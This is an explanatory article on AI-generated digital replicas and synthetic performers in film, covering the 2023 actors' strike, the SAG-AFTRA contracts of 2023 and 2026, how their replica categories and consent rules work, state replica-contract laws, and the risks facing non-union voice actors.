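# Synthetic performers, digital replicas and likeness rights in film and media

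## AI copies of performers, invented performers and the 2023 actors' strike

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or appearance, which producers use to show that person doing something they never did. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated figure that passes for a human actor but that viewers cannot identify as any real person and that no real person voices. For example, a studio makes a digital replica when it uses software to speak new lines in a famous actor's voice, and a synthetic performer when it uses software to invent a waitress for a diner scene. Likeness rights are the rights people have, under contract and law, to control such uses of their faces and voices.

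Digital replicas and synthetic performers can look equally real on screen. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". For him, the difference is that a replica depicts a real performer who can refuse consent and must be paid, whereas a synthetic performer does not.

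### Ways of making a replica or a synthetic performer

Film-makers copied stars with computers long before generative AI. For the 1987 short *Rendez-vous in Montreal*, a team led by Nadia Magnenat Thalmann and Daniel Thalmann photographed plaster models of Marilyn Monroe and Humphrey Bogart from several angles, rebuilt the shapes in three dimensions and animated them. Lawyers were soon discussing what rights a digitised dead star might have.

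Scanning is the modern successor to that method. The performer stands among cameras or in front of a laser scanner, which records the face and body from all sides, and software turns the recordings into a three-dimensional model. Animators then move the model by hand or with motion captured from someone else. Scanning requires the performer to be physically present, so the performer has at least one chance to refuse. Filmmakers can use the model to fill out a crowd or show a fall that would injure a stunt performer. They can also use it to guide newer video generators. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the Chinese company's Seedance 2.5 model accepts "clay renders", plain untextured pictures of a 3D model, as a guide for finished footage.

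Face replacement starts with footage of a stand-in. Software learns the target's face from existing photographs and film, then lays it over the stand-in's head so that it follows the stand-in's expressions. In the Tom Cruise videos that spread on TikTok in 2021, the impersonator Miles Fisher did the acting and the effects artist Chris Ume added Cruise's face. De-ageing gives an actor their own younger face, though not always with AI. For *The Irishman* (2019), the effects team made Robert De Niro younger mostly with conventional computer graphics, and used an AI program only to compare the results with old footage. As of 2026, this kind of work no longer needs a separate specialist program. Seedance 2.5 users can edit chosen moments of a clip and guide the edit with reference material.

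A voice-cloning model learns a speaker's timbre, accent and rhythm from recorded speech, then reads any new text in that voice. For a working actor, every film they have made already provides a sample. In 2026 an AI agent can carry out the cloning as one step in a longer job. In an experiment reported by the Chinese business outlet 深眸财经 (2026) in *AI视频生成没有「终局」*, the online creator Nate Herk gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a single open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about its own release. Astra did the research, wrote the script, used tools to generate narration in a cloned voice, and edited the result into a video ready to publish.

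Video generators require the least involvement from the person whose likeness they produce. A model trained on a great deal of existing video turns a written description, or a set of pictures and clips, into new footage. A user can describe an imaginary person to create a synthetic performer, or supply photographs of a real actor to create a replica without the actor's knowledge. Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance launched in July 2026, takes up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips at once and returns up to 30 seconds of video with sound, which the user can extend in further rounds to several minutes. This is near the top of the current range. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) gives the standard clip length in November 2026 as 15 to 30 seconds and describes sound as a baseline expectation. One of the three best models on quality has open weights, so anyone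 can download it and run it without a company monitoring its use.

Keeping a character's face consistent between shots is still hard in AI-generated video. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 test of four Chinese video models, opens with working creators' complaints that the lead character's face changes from one shot to the next. The testers spent about 100 yuan on only a few videos, so regenerating a shot until the face is right gets expensive. These problems are harder to accept in a feature film than in a ten-second advertisement.

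Contracts already cover digital replicas made without scanning the actor. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the terms of SAG-AFTRA's video game agreement apply to replicas that a company makes by typing a performer's name into a generative system. The name is enough because the model's training data already included the performer's face or voice.

### Unions, studios and AI companies

SAG-AFTRA says it represents about 160,000 people, including actors, dancers, stunt performers, voiceover artists and broadcasters. It negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the Hollywood studios and streaming services. SAG-AFTRA's *An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update* lists Amazon, Apple, Disney, NBCUniversal, Netflix, Paramount, Sony and Warner Bros. Discovery among the companies the AMPTP represents. The AMPTP also negotiates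 with the writers' and directors' guilds, and when it makes a concession to one union, the next union tends to demand it too.

When SAG-AFTRA's members approved their 2026 contract, the British performers' union Equity announced that it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", the law firm Wiggin reported. That November, Equity reached its own deal with Pact, which represents independent film and television producers in Britain. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) reports that under the deal a producer gets permission for one specific project instead of "blanket consent", and that Equity's leadership recommended the deal to the 8,000 members who could vote on it.

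AI companies such as ByteDance, OpenAI and Kuaishou, the owner of the Kling video model, take no part in this bargaining, and a contract between a union and film producers does not bind them. Amazon is an unusual case because it makes both films and AI models. As an indication of these companies' size, an investment round in November 2026 valued Kling at about $18 billion, more than Kuaishou's own stock market value, according to DoNews. An American performer's main legal tool against companies outside the union contracts is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name, voice or appearance. Its scope varies by state, and Congress has not enacted a federal version.

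### The 2023 strike

SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract was due to expire on 30 June 2023. On 5 June, nearly 98% of voting members authorised a strike. The union and the studios extended the contract to 12 July but failed to reach a new agreement. The union's national board voted unanimously to strike on 13 July, Broadway News reported, and actors walked out on 14 July. Hollywood's writers had been on strike since 2 May, and the two unions had not been on strike at the same time for more than sixty years.

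The union and the studios would probably have had a serious dispute over money even without the issue of AI. The union wanted an 11% pay rise in the first year to make up for inflation, and said the studios would offer no more than 5%. It also wanted a share of streaming revenue. The AMPTP said this would cost more than $800 million a year, and the union replied that it came to less than 57 cents per subscriber.

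AI raised a different fear, of losing the work altogether. In its summer 2023 magazine, SAG-AFTRA told members that the technology could now create new performances from existing footage. It saw the greatest danger in the large studios, because a studio that owns the copyright in an actor's old films already has footage from which to make a replica. The studios have long disliked writing contract terms for technology without an established pattern of use, and TheWrap attributes the 2023 impasse on AI partly to that reluctance.

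The most heated dispute was over background actors, the people who fill out crowds and street scenes. As talks collapsed, AMPTP complained that the union had dismissed its offers, including "a groundbreaking AI proposal that protects actors' digital likenesses". At the press conference announcing the strike, Crabtree-Ireland said on the union's behalf that the proposal would let a company scan a background actor, pay for one day and own the scan. By his account, the company could then use the actor's likeness in any later production "for the rest of eternity", without asking the actor or paying again.

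The studios denied this the same day in AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023). The alliance said its current proposal allowed a company to use the replica only in the film for which it had hired the actor, and that any other use required the actor's consent and separate bargaining, subject to a minimum payment. Five days later, AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023) described the offer in more detail. A producer would need written consent, with a description of the intended use, before making a replica of anyone, and new consent and payment for any later use. Background actors would have the same protection as principal performers, and existing rules on how many union background actors a production must hire each day would stay in force.

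These accounts contradict each other on whether reuse needed consent. The AMPTP's account is more specific, while the union's changed slightly, from a day's pay at the press conference to "half a day's labor" in its strike update. But the studios were defending their "current" proposal, so there may have been an earlier, harsher draft.

Even on the studios' version, much depends on when the actor consents. Someone who has turned up for a day's work and needs the money will find it hard to refuse to sign a form. Background actors must sign a voucher, a work slip, to get paid, and SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024) answers a question from an actor whose voucher gave the producer permission to use a "simulated likeness and voice". The union replied that producers must bargain over replicas and that such language can be void. An opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, *Dear SAG-AFTRA,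 don’t feel pressure to make a deal* (2023), repeats second-hand stories of background actors whose employers scanned them without warning or any chance to decline. The stories explain why members found the union's account easy to believe.

The same column explains why principal actors cared. Hollywood work is hard to get without an agent, an agent is hard to get without being eligible for the union, and many people become eligible through background jobs. If replicas filled the crowds, new actors would lose one of the main ways into the profession. The hiring quotas that the AMPTP promised to keep partly address this, since they require a producer to hire union background actors only up to a set number.

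The union also said the studios wanted to change principal performers' dialogue, and even create new scenes, without informed consent, and to train AI systems on performances without consent or pay. The AMPTP replied to the first complaint that no one could change the nature of an actor's performance without telling the actor and getting consent, except in ordinary editing and post-production. Its 18 July list included nothing about training.

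AI was still holding up a deal in early November. TVLine's *Proposed No-Consent Use Of Dead, Scanned Actors Holds Up SAG-AFTRA Talks* reported a late dispute over scans of performers who had since died. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) describes the reported demand as a right to make replicas of dead actors without consent from either the estate or the union. The union rejected what the studios called their "last, best, and final offer". Common Dreams' *'A Nightmare Scenario'* (2023) attributes the rejection to weak AI terms.

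SAG-AFTRA's negotiating committee unanimously approved a deal on 8 November, and the strike ended at 12:01 a.m. the next day. It had lasted 118 days, longer than any other in the union's history. The AMPTP, which negotiated for the studios, listed "extensive consent and compensation protections in the use of artificial intelligence" among the contract's merits. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the AI terms largely matched those the union had offered independent producers in an interim agreement during the strike. Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland (2023), the union's president and its chief negotiator, reported that 78.33% of voters approved the contract on a turnout of 38.15%.

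### The 2026 contract

By the time of the actors' next contract talks with the studios, attention had moved towards synthetic performers, largely because of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that a British company began promoting in 2025. According to AMPTP (2026), the talks opened on 9 February 2026, paused on 15 March, resumed on 27 April and produced a deal on 2 May. The studios used the pause to bargain with the writers. Associated Press (2026) called the negotiations "drama-free" and noted that a walkout had never looked likely.

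SAG-AFTRA's four-year agreement with the studios again included AI terms. Negotiators agreed that producers must notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer in a human role. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, producers must also have an "articulable business reason" to scan someone and may not use a performer's replica to replace that performer during a strike. The strike rule protects the union as much as the individual, because a strike puts little pressure on a studio that can keep filming with copies of the strikers.

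SAG-AFTRA accepted a four-year term instead of the usual three in exchange for other gains. Its *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the studios proposed the longer term for stability. The extra year also means the AI clauses have to last longer, while AI tools change every few months.

In 2026, members approved the contract by 91.42% on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The majority was larger than in 2023, but the share of eligible members who voted yes fell from about 30% to less than 18%. The low turnout after calm talks may reflect contentment or indifference, and the figures don't show which. Some members objected. Chuck Slavin, a background actor who had run for union president, told reporters that the contract "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers"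 when it should have drawn a firm line, according to Miami Herald's *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios*. Crabtree-Ireland argues that the contract's rules will keep synthetic performers the exception.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2023 | Hollywood's writers go on strike |
| 5 June 2023 | SAG-AFTRA members authorise a strike |
| 14 July 2023 | The actors' strike begins |
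| 27 September 2023 | The writers' strike ends |
| 9 November 2023 | The actors' strike ends after 118 days |
| 5 December 2023 | Members ratify the 2023 contract |
| 9 February 2026 | Talks on the next contract open |
| 2 May 2026 | SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP reach a tentative agreement |
| 4 June 2026 | Members ratify the 2026 contract, with 91.42% in favour on a 19.25% turnout |
| 1 July 2026 | The 2026 contract takes effect and runs to 30 June 2030 |

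## Deciding which kind of AI performance it is

A producer who wants a computer-made figure in a film has to classify it first. If the figure copies an actor, the producer generally needs that actor's consent. If it is an invented person, the producer must notify the union, and no individual actor has a say. Pay and the remedy for a breach also depend on this classification. The definitions come from SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement that set out the deal after that year's strike. The 2026 contract changed some of these definitions.

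### The questions in order

The producer should start with the footage. If the actor recorded the scene and the producer then changes how the actor looks or sounds in it, the change is a digital alteration. It needs consent unless the result remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Ordinary post-production work also needs no consent. This includes cosmetic retouching, noise reduction, changes of speed or pitch, visual effects and even "an adjustment in dialogue". Under the 2023 wording, a producer could try to justify a change with a script written after the shoot. The 2026 contract counts only a script the performer had received by their last day performing the scene, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

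If the figure does something nobody filmed, the next question is whether the producer copied someone it had hired. An employment-based digital replica has four elements in the 2023 text. It reproduces the performer's voice or likeness in connection with a job on a production under the contract, the producer makes it with digital technology, the performer physically participates in making it, and its purpose is to show the performer in pictures or sound they did not perform. A copy can meet this definition even if viewers don't recognise anyone. Recognition matters later, because the rules on using the replica apply only when it gives the "clear impression" that the performer did the work.

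An employment-based replica stays in that category, rather than becoming "independently created," when a producer uses it in another film, even if the actor has no job on that film.

Background actors have a separate category, the background actor digital replica. This is a copy of the actor's voice or likeness, made with digital technology and, in the 2023 text, with the actor's physical participation, and used to show the actor in a scene they did not appear in. The definition does not require the actor to be recognizable, which makes sense because background actors are meant to blend into a crowd.

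A digital replica counts as independently created if it is intended to give, and does give, the clear impression of a real performer whom viewers can identify by voice or appearance. It must also play a character rather than the performer as themselves, and the performer must have no employment arrangement for that role. The name can mislead, since such a replica may be legitimate. The Association of Talent Agents gives the example of a replica that the performer created and already owned a version of before the producer became involved.

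The last category is the synthetic performer, a figure that is intended to pass, and does pass, for a human performer whom viewers cannot recognise as any real person. No human voices it, it is not a digital replica, and the production has hired nobody for the role. The contract's rules cover figures made with generative AI, which the memorandum defines as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them. They therefore don't apply to an invented human whom animators model by conventional means. The 2026 contract shortened the name to "Synthetic" and limited when producers may use one.

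### Replicas made without a scan

Because the 2023 text required physical participation for an employment-based replica, a very close copy of an actor on the payroll could fit no category. Suppose a producer hired an actor, never scanned her, and built a copy from the film's own footage. On a strict reading, the copy was not employment-based, because she had taken no part in making it. It was not independently created, because the production employed her in the role, and it was not a synthetic performer, because viewers would recognise her. The memorandum does not define "physical participation", and the union could have argued that acting on camera counts.

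The 2026 contract makes clear that a replica of a principal or background actor made from a film's own footage counts as employment-based, even without a scan. The Association of Talent Agents reports that "all associated protections and requirements apply". The law firm Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes extensive revisions to the rules on both employment-based and independently created replicas.

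The change is in the film and television contract. A separate agreement, *MOA Network Code 2024* (2024), covers work such as hosting, announcing and dancing as well as acting, and its definition still requires physical participation. A dancer working under that agreement cannot simply rely on the film actors' new rule.

### Naming an actor in a prompt

The memorandum has a special rule for synthetic performers with a "principal facial feature" (eyes, nose, mouth or ears) that is recognisable as a specific real performer's. If a producer deliberately creates such a synthetic performer by putting the real performer's name and the feature in a prompt to a generative tool, the producer must get that performer's consent and bargain with them, but has no further duty to negotiate with the union over the synthetic performer.

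SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members, gives the example of a prompt for a woman with one performer's eyes, another's nose and a third's mouth, which would require the producer to get consent from all three. In the guide, the rule applies when a prompt uses a performer's name "or" facial feature, but the contract has "and", so the rule is narrower than members might expect. A producer who leaves out the name does not trigger it by describing an actor's eyes in minute detail or, on a literal reading, by uploading the actor's photograph, which matters now that video generators such as Seedance 2.5 work from reference images. The rule also does not cover hair, jawline or voice.

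### Stunts, masks, creatures and crowds

A footnote in the memorandum exempts two kinds of shot from the rules on using an employment-based replica: action that no human could perform "without serious risk to life or health", and scenes in which the performer is not recognisable, such as one with a masked character. The exemptions do not apply to the rules on making the replica, so a producer who scans an actor for a masked sword fight still has to give notice and get consent for the scan. The first exemption does not cover stunts that a trained stunt performer can do safely, such as some falls.

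This exemption covers only replicas of hired performers, not synthetic performers. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that if a producer cites safety as the reason for creating a synthetic performer, the union will ask why the producer can't use a replica of a member instead.

The synthetic-performer rule does not cover non-human characters, because producers have customarily generated them without hiring a performer. A dragon is clearly excluded, but a robot with a perfectly human face is harder to classify because it may pass for a human performer. Crabtree-Ireland mentions synthetic characters among the reasons producers give for wanting a synthetic performer, which suggests that the union expects to bargain over at least some of these characters.

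The background-actor rules do not apply to "tiling", in which film-makers repeat footage of a small crowd across the frame until it fills a stadium. Tiling repeats a performance the extras gave, whereas a background replica puts an extra into a scene they were not present for.

The producers justify these exclusions by custom. The memorandum's replica section opens by acknowledging that producers have long used computer graphics and effects to replicate or alter performers, from planning through to marketing, and "may continue to do so, consistent with their historical practices". The network television agreement repeats the clause. The clause makes good practical sense, because effects work often involves an actor's image, and if every wire removal or composite needed a signature, any actor could hold up a finished film.

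The phrase "historical practices" could refer to a result or a method. A producer who uses a video generator to make an actor look younger could cite *The Irishman* to argue that de-ageing is an established practice, and the union could reply that the generator is new. The memorandum has no list of approved practices to settle the argument, but its definition of generative AI helps the union because it separates generative AI from the "traditional AI" already used in effects work.

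### Six invented cases

1. A detective series hires an actress for two days. The producer later wants her in a corridor scene that nobody shot and builds her from existing footage of the episode. This is an employment-based replica. Before 2026, the lack of a scan would have put that in doubt.

2. A heist film shows a famous actor, whom the production has not hired, as a safe-cracker. This is an independently created replica. If the copy instead plays the actor as himself, chatting at a party, it fails the requirement that it play a character. The contract then has no replica category for it, and the actor would have to look elsewhere, for example to the right of publicity.

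3. A producer scans an extra for a market scene and puts the copy in a coronation crowd. This is a background actor digital replica. If the producer gives the copy a principal role as an innkeeper, the category stays the same but the extra is owed a principal performer's pay.

4. A producer asks a generator for a villain with one named actor's eyes and another's mouth. If viewers can recognise those features but not either actor as a whole, the villain is a synthetic performer under the prompted-feature rule, and both actors must consent. If one actor's face dominates so strongly that viewers take the villain for that actor, and the producer intended this, it is an independently created replica.

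5. An AI-generated receptionist resembles nobody, and a human actor records her lines. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* states that a character with a live performer's voice is not a synthetic performer, although the contract still covers the voice work. This gives producers an easy way around the notice rule. They can hire someone for a short voice session and generate the face of a character whom another actor might have played on screen.

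6. An actor films the line "I forgive you", and the producer uses software to turn it into "I will never forgive you". This is a digital alteration. The producer might call it an adjustment in dialogue, but the new line reverses the scene as written and performed, so the actor has much the better argument that it needs consent.

### What a wrong label changes

If the producer of the heist film labels its safe-cracker a synthetic performer, the famous actor loses the right to refuse and any claim to a fee under the replica rules. The producer negotiates with the union instead. Money from those negotiations might never reach the actor. When SAG-AFTRA answered members' questions in 2023, it had not yet worked out who would receive it.

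A producer needs no consent for an independently created replica where the First Amendment protects the use, for example in satire, a docudrama or a biographical film, but the rules for employment-based replicas contain no such exception. A studio that reuses an old employment-based scan of an actor in a biographical film therefore needs consent, and could try to avoid this by describing the scan as independently created. Under the 2023 terms it could also have saved money that way, because only the reuse of employment-based replicas had a minimum price. The 2026 contract sets the day performer rate as the minimum for independently created replicas too.

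A copy that a studio builds today from a film the actor made ten years ago is harder to classify. The footage came from a job, but the studio did not make the copy in connection with that job. "Independently created" looks like the better description, and it would make the free-speech exception available.

If a producer describes a newly created crowd as tiling, extras lose the protection of the consent requirement and of the rule against using replicas to avoid hiring the required number of background actors. A principal actor can lose pay if the producer treats a new scene as an alteration of an old one. Using a replica instead of bringing the actor back to the set can entitle the actor to pay for the working days it replaced, but the alteration rule provides for no such payment.

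The SAG-AFTRA memorandum sends disputes over how a performance was labeled to arbitration and limits the remedy to damages. Even if an actor later proves that the label was wrong, the arbitrator cannot use the memorandum's AI rules to order a scene removed from the film. For synthetic performers, the 2026 contract allows damages above what a human would have earned in the role.

### The missing test for "recognisable"

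Much of this classification depends on whether viewers can recognise a real performer, but the memorandum has no test for recognition. It has no rule on whose judgement counts or how many people must see the resemblance. A devoted fan, a casual viewer and the actor's own agent will often disagree.

A human-looking figure can be neither a replica nor a synthetic performer, because each definition requires both an intention and a clear impression. Suppose a video model produces a waiter who looks just like a well-known character actor, though nobody asked for the likeness. The waiter is not an independently created replica, because the producer did not intend a recognisable copy. He is not a synthetic performer either, because viewers recognise the actor. The prompted-feature rule does not apply, since nobody typed the actor's name. A face that reminds half the audience of an actor can also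 fall outside both definitions, because it gives no clear impression of either the actor or a stranger.

SAG-AFTRA interprets the distinction more favorably to its members. In its answers to them, it says that a figure that "resembles" an actual performer is a replica, and that a synthetic performer must not be "based on an actual performer". Neither phrase is in the contract's definitions. An arbitrator might still prefer the union's reading, because otherwise a producer could put a convincing copy of an actor in a film without having to consult anyone. The actor would have to show what the producer intended, and the producer has the best evidence, the prompts and reference images.

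A face-matching score would give a more definite answer, but a producer could then adjust a face until its score fell just below the threshold. The contract's definitions also do not determine what counts as unlawful imitation under state law, and the proposed federal NO FAKES Act has its own definition.

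## Getting valid consent from a performer

Under the Hollywood contract, a performer agrees separately to the making of a digital replica and to its use. An actress can let a studio scan her and still refuse to let it use the replica in the scene it had planned. The 2023 memorandum set most of the consent rules, and the 2026 contract tightened them.

### Before the scan

The producer must tell a performer about a scan at least 48 hours beforehand, or at the time of hiring if that is less than 48 hours before the scan. The performer's consent has to be "clear and conspicuous". It can be a clause in the employment contract that the performer signs or initials separately, or a separate document that the performer signs. For a background actor, the clause can be on the voucher, also signed or initialed separately. SAG-AFTRA tells members that the wording should stand out, for instance in bold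 or capital letters, and that a producer can't rely on consent "buried in the fine print".

SAG-AFTRA tells its members that a producer must give them notice and get their consent 48 hours ahead. In the union's contract memorandum, the 48 hours apply only to the notice, and there is no deadline for consent. A producer could give notice on Monday and hand over the consent form in the make-up chair on Wednesday morning, though the actor would at least have had two days to call an agent.

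Since 2026 the producer has also needed an "articulable business reason" for the scan, which makes it harder to scan a whole cast just in case. But the performer may never learn the reason, because producers do not have to disclose it automatically when they hire someone, according to the Association of Talent Agents.

The notice rule is less clear for replicas that a producer builds from a film's own footage. The 48 hours count back from when the producer needs the performer's services, but making a replica from footage requires none. An actor in that position depends mainly on the right to refuse the use.

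### Describing the use

A producer who wants to put a replica into new footage or sound needs the performer's consent, which must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. The producer can get this consent in the employment contract on the day of hiring if the replica is for the film the performer is working on.

The memorandum does not define "reasonably specific", and the phrase drew immediate criticism. Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* cites it as an example of the deal's vague language. In slides for the Production Guild, a British film-industry association, Carter lists it among the "deliberate / acknowledged grey areas" that the parties left for later interpretation. There is a practical case for some vagueness, because a director rarely knows every shot when a performer is hired, and a very strict rule would require a new signature each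 time a shot changed. The risk is that a producer will describe the use only as "scenes in the film" and claim that this is specific enough.

SAG-AFTRA tells members that a studio cannot take one general permission for a whole television series. The studio has to name each episode in which the replica will appear and describe what the replica will do there, and any change needs new consent. An arbitrator does not have to follow this guidance, but the same standard would work for a film, with scenes in place of episodes.

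The rules are stricter for using the replica in any other production, or in another medium such as a game. The producer must bargain separately and get signed consent before the use, and it cannot ask for that consent when it hires the performer. The performer therefore already has the original job when asked, and can refuse without losing it.

Trilogies and other planned groups of films are an exception. A studio can get consent for all of them when it first hires the performer if it names each project and describes the intended use in each. That consent counts for a later film only if the studio also employs the performer on it, or if the performer has died by the time production starts. If a studio doesn't employ a living actress on the second film, it therefore can't rely on that consent to keep her character in the film with a replica.

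For an independently created replica, the producer must get signed consent, with the same kind of description, before "exploitation". The memorandum does not define "exploitation" either. A producer might read it as permission to build the whole scene first and ask just before release, when a refusal would be expensive for everyone.

### When the producer needs no consent

No consent is necessary where the footage or sound "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Since 2026, a script written after the shoot no longer counts, but the producer only has to have provided the script, whether or not the actor read it or agreed to it. A rewrite delivered the night before the actor's last day on the scene would seem to qualify.

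Routine post-production is also exempt. Besides the retouching and sound work already described, this includes continuity fixes and changes that a broadcaster's standards department or a ratings board calls for. Footnotes limit the standards and ratings changes to those that make a scene meet stricter standards or suit a wider audience, so a producer can't use the exemption to make it more explicit. A producer may also alter dialogue or pictures to sell a film in a particular market. The memorandum's example is an in-flight version with the talk of a plane crash removed.

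The 2023 terms also let a studio dub an actor into another language without consent, using a clone of the actor's voice and matching lip movements. The union explained at the time that its contracts already permitted dubbing. But ordinary dubbing uses another actor's voice, while replica dubbing makes the original actor appear to speak a language they may not understand. The 2026 contract requires consent for replica dubbing, but only for productions that start photography on or after 1 July 2027. Productions that start earlier stay under the old rule, whenever they are released.

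### After the performer has signed

Several of the 2026 additions limit what a producer can do with a replica it already has permission to make. The broadest is the strike rule. The 2023 replica rules had no exception for strikes, so consent signed before a strike would still have been valid during it. Now a producer cannot use a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work. Work that needs no consent can continue, so a studio can still finish the effects on scenes its actors shot before the strike.

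The contract forbids producers to use a replica to show an underage performer nude or in simulated sexual activity. Producers also may not use anyone's fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except in security equipment such as a fingerprint lock on a studio door.

Producers must limit access to a replica to people with a legitimate business need and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent copying. A producer that sells a replica stays responsible for whatever the buyer does unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the replica rules in writing, including arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and can't refuse unreasonably. Without this rule, a studio could sell an actor's scans to a company that had never signed a union contract, and the actor would struggle to enforce limits on their use.

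The contract gives performers no veto over the use of their performances to train an AI model. If an unaffiliated company pays a producer to license performances for training a commercial model that the public can use, the producer must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence. A studio that trains an in-house model does not have to do either.

### The California and New York statutes

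Performers outside the union contracts can turn to two state statutes, and so can anyone else who sells personal or professional services. California passed its statute as a bill called AB 2602. Under California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, a court will not enforce a replica clause if all of the following are true:

- The clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
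- It has no reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose collective agreement expressly deals with replicas.

A lawyer's involvement saves the clause only if the commercial terms are clear and conspicuous in a document that the person signed or initialled. The New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* sets almost the same conditions. Both statutes excuse a missing description if the use fits the contract and the "fundamental character" of what the person recorded. This test is close to the union contract's "substantially as scripted" test.

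The two laws differ in ways that affect older contracts. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general obligations law* (2023) contains the New York start date.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reach in time | New performances fixed on or after 1 January 2025 | Contracts made or modified on or after 1 January 2025 |
| What counts as a replica | A highly realistic, readily identifiable voice or likeness, including a real performance whose fundamental character someone has materially altered | A simulation that a layperson could not readily tell from the real voice or likeness |
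| Effect | The clause is unenforceable for the new performance | The clause is void and unenforceable for the new performance |

Suppose a presenter signed away "all digital uses" of her voice in 2019, and a company clones it in 2026. As worded, the California statute can apply to the 2019 clause because the new performance dates from 2026. The New York statute can apply only if the parties have changed the contract since the start of 2025.

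New York's wording on lawyers is also ambiguous. The condition applies where the person "was not" represented by a lawyer "and the licensing terms are not stated clearly". On one reading, a clear and separately signed clause survives even if the person had no lawyer. On the other, which matches California's law, the clause needs both a lawyer and clear terms. The law firm Littler summarises the condition as the absence of a lawyer or union, and notes that a clause survives unless it fails on all three counts.

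These laws are narrow. A specific clause is enforceable even if the performer signed it without advice, and a vague clause can be too if the performer's lawyer negotiated it. Striking out a clause stops the company from arguing that the performer agreed, but the performer still needs another claim, such as the right of publicity, to recover any money.

### Two clauses for the same part

Imagine that a producer hires an actress for five days to play Mara, a harbour pilot, in a film called *The Skerry*. The producer wants a replica for one scene that it can't fit into those five days. A bad clause might read:

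> Performer agrees that Producer may create digital replicas of Performer and use them in the Picture and related works, in any manner and in all media.

A better one would be:

> Producer may scan Performer's face and body on 9 March for about two hours. Producer may use the replica only in *The Skerry*, in scene 41, where Mara walks along the pier at night and speaks the six lines in the script of 3 March. Any other use needs Performer's new written consent. Performer's initials: ____

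Under the union contract, the first clause fails on almost every point. It has no separate signature, "in any manner" does not describe a use, and "related works" is an attempt to get consent at hiring for other productions. The producer would have to ask again before putting the replica on the pier.

The better clause specifies what people will see the actress do and which words they will hear. If the director later wants Mara to weep at a funeral, he has to ask for her consent. This gives the producer less flexibility, because a rewrite that moves scene 41 to a railway station would also need her agreement. The parties could avoid this by allowing changes of setting but not of words or action.

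Under the state statutes, whether the actress can escape the bad clause depends on who represented her. If she had no lawyer and no union, she can get it struck out in either state. If a lawyer negotiated it and the commercial terms were clear, conspicuous and initialled, it stands, however vague it is about the use. If she is working under the SAG-AFTRA contract, the statutes don't help her because that contract already covers replicas, so she has to go to arbitration instead.

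### Whether consent at hiring is free

The main objection to these rules is that a producer can make a scan a condition of the job. "It's coercion. You don't really have a choice," one critic says in the Los Angeles Times article *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023). On this view, a separate signature doesn't prove that the actor consented freely, because they may have signed only to get the work.

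The union does not deny that a producer can turn away a performer who declines a scan. In its guidance on consent, SAG-AFTRA responds that performers now find out in advance and can decide whether to take the job on those terms. This is a real improvement on being sent to a scanning booth halfway through a shooting day, but it does not address the critics' complaint, which is about bargaining power. A well-known actor can strike out the clause, but two days' warning gives a background actor no more power to do so.

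The union's stronger argument is that studios are banned from obtaining consent for other productions when they hire an actor. An actor pressured into accepting a scan gives up control only over a described use in one film. The actor may still feel pressure to agree to later requests, for fear of losing the next job with the same studio. But a replica limited to one film does far less to replace the actor's future work, which was what members feared most in 2023.

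A requirement to be scanned is more like a requirement to appear nude than like the night shoots or haircuts that actors accept at hiring without anyone calling their contracts invalid. Scans and nude scenes both involve lasting images of someone's body. Under the 2023 memorandum, a background actor who did not get timely notice of a nude scene can refuse it and still collect a full day's pay. The scanning rules contain no matching guarantee. Adding one would be a fairly cheap way to make refusal more realistic, at least for an actor who first hears about the scan on set.

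### Voice actors without a union contract

Many voice actors work from home for clients who have never signed a union agreement, and they have less protection than the actors in that argument. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (Sharma, Zhou and Berisha, 2025) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 20 professional voice actors who had between 4 and 20 years' experience. The interviews covered how the actors find work, audition, sign contracts and hand over files.

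The actors interviewed regarded auditions, which take place before there is any contract to sign, as one of the riskiest stages. Some job platforms allow anonymous clients, so an actor may not be able to tell a real casting call from an attempt to collect voice samples for a speech model. Actors often sign non-disclosure agreements that protect the client, but get no agreement limiting what the client does with the sample. One actor described a client who used an audition recording in the finished job and booked the actor only afterwards. The actors look for warning signs, such as a request for an unusually long sample.

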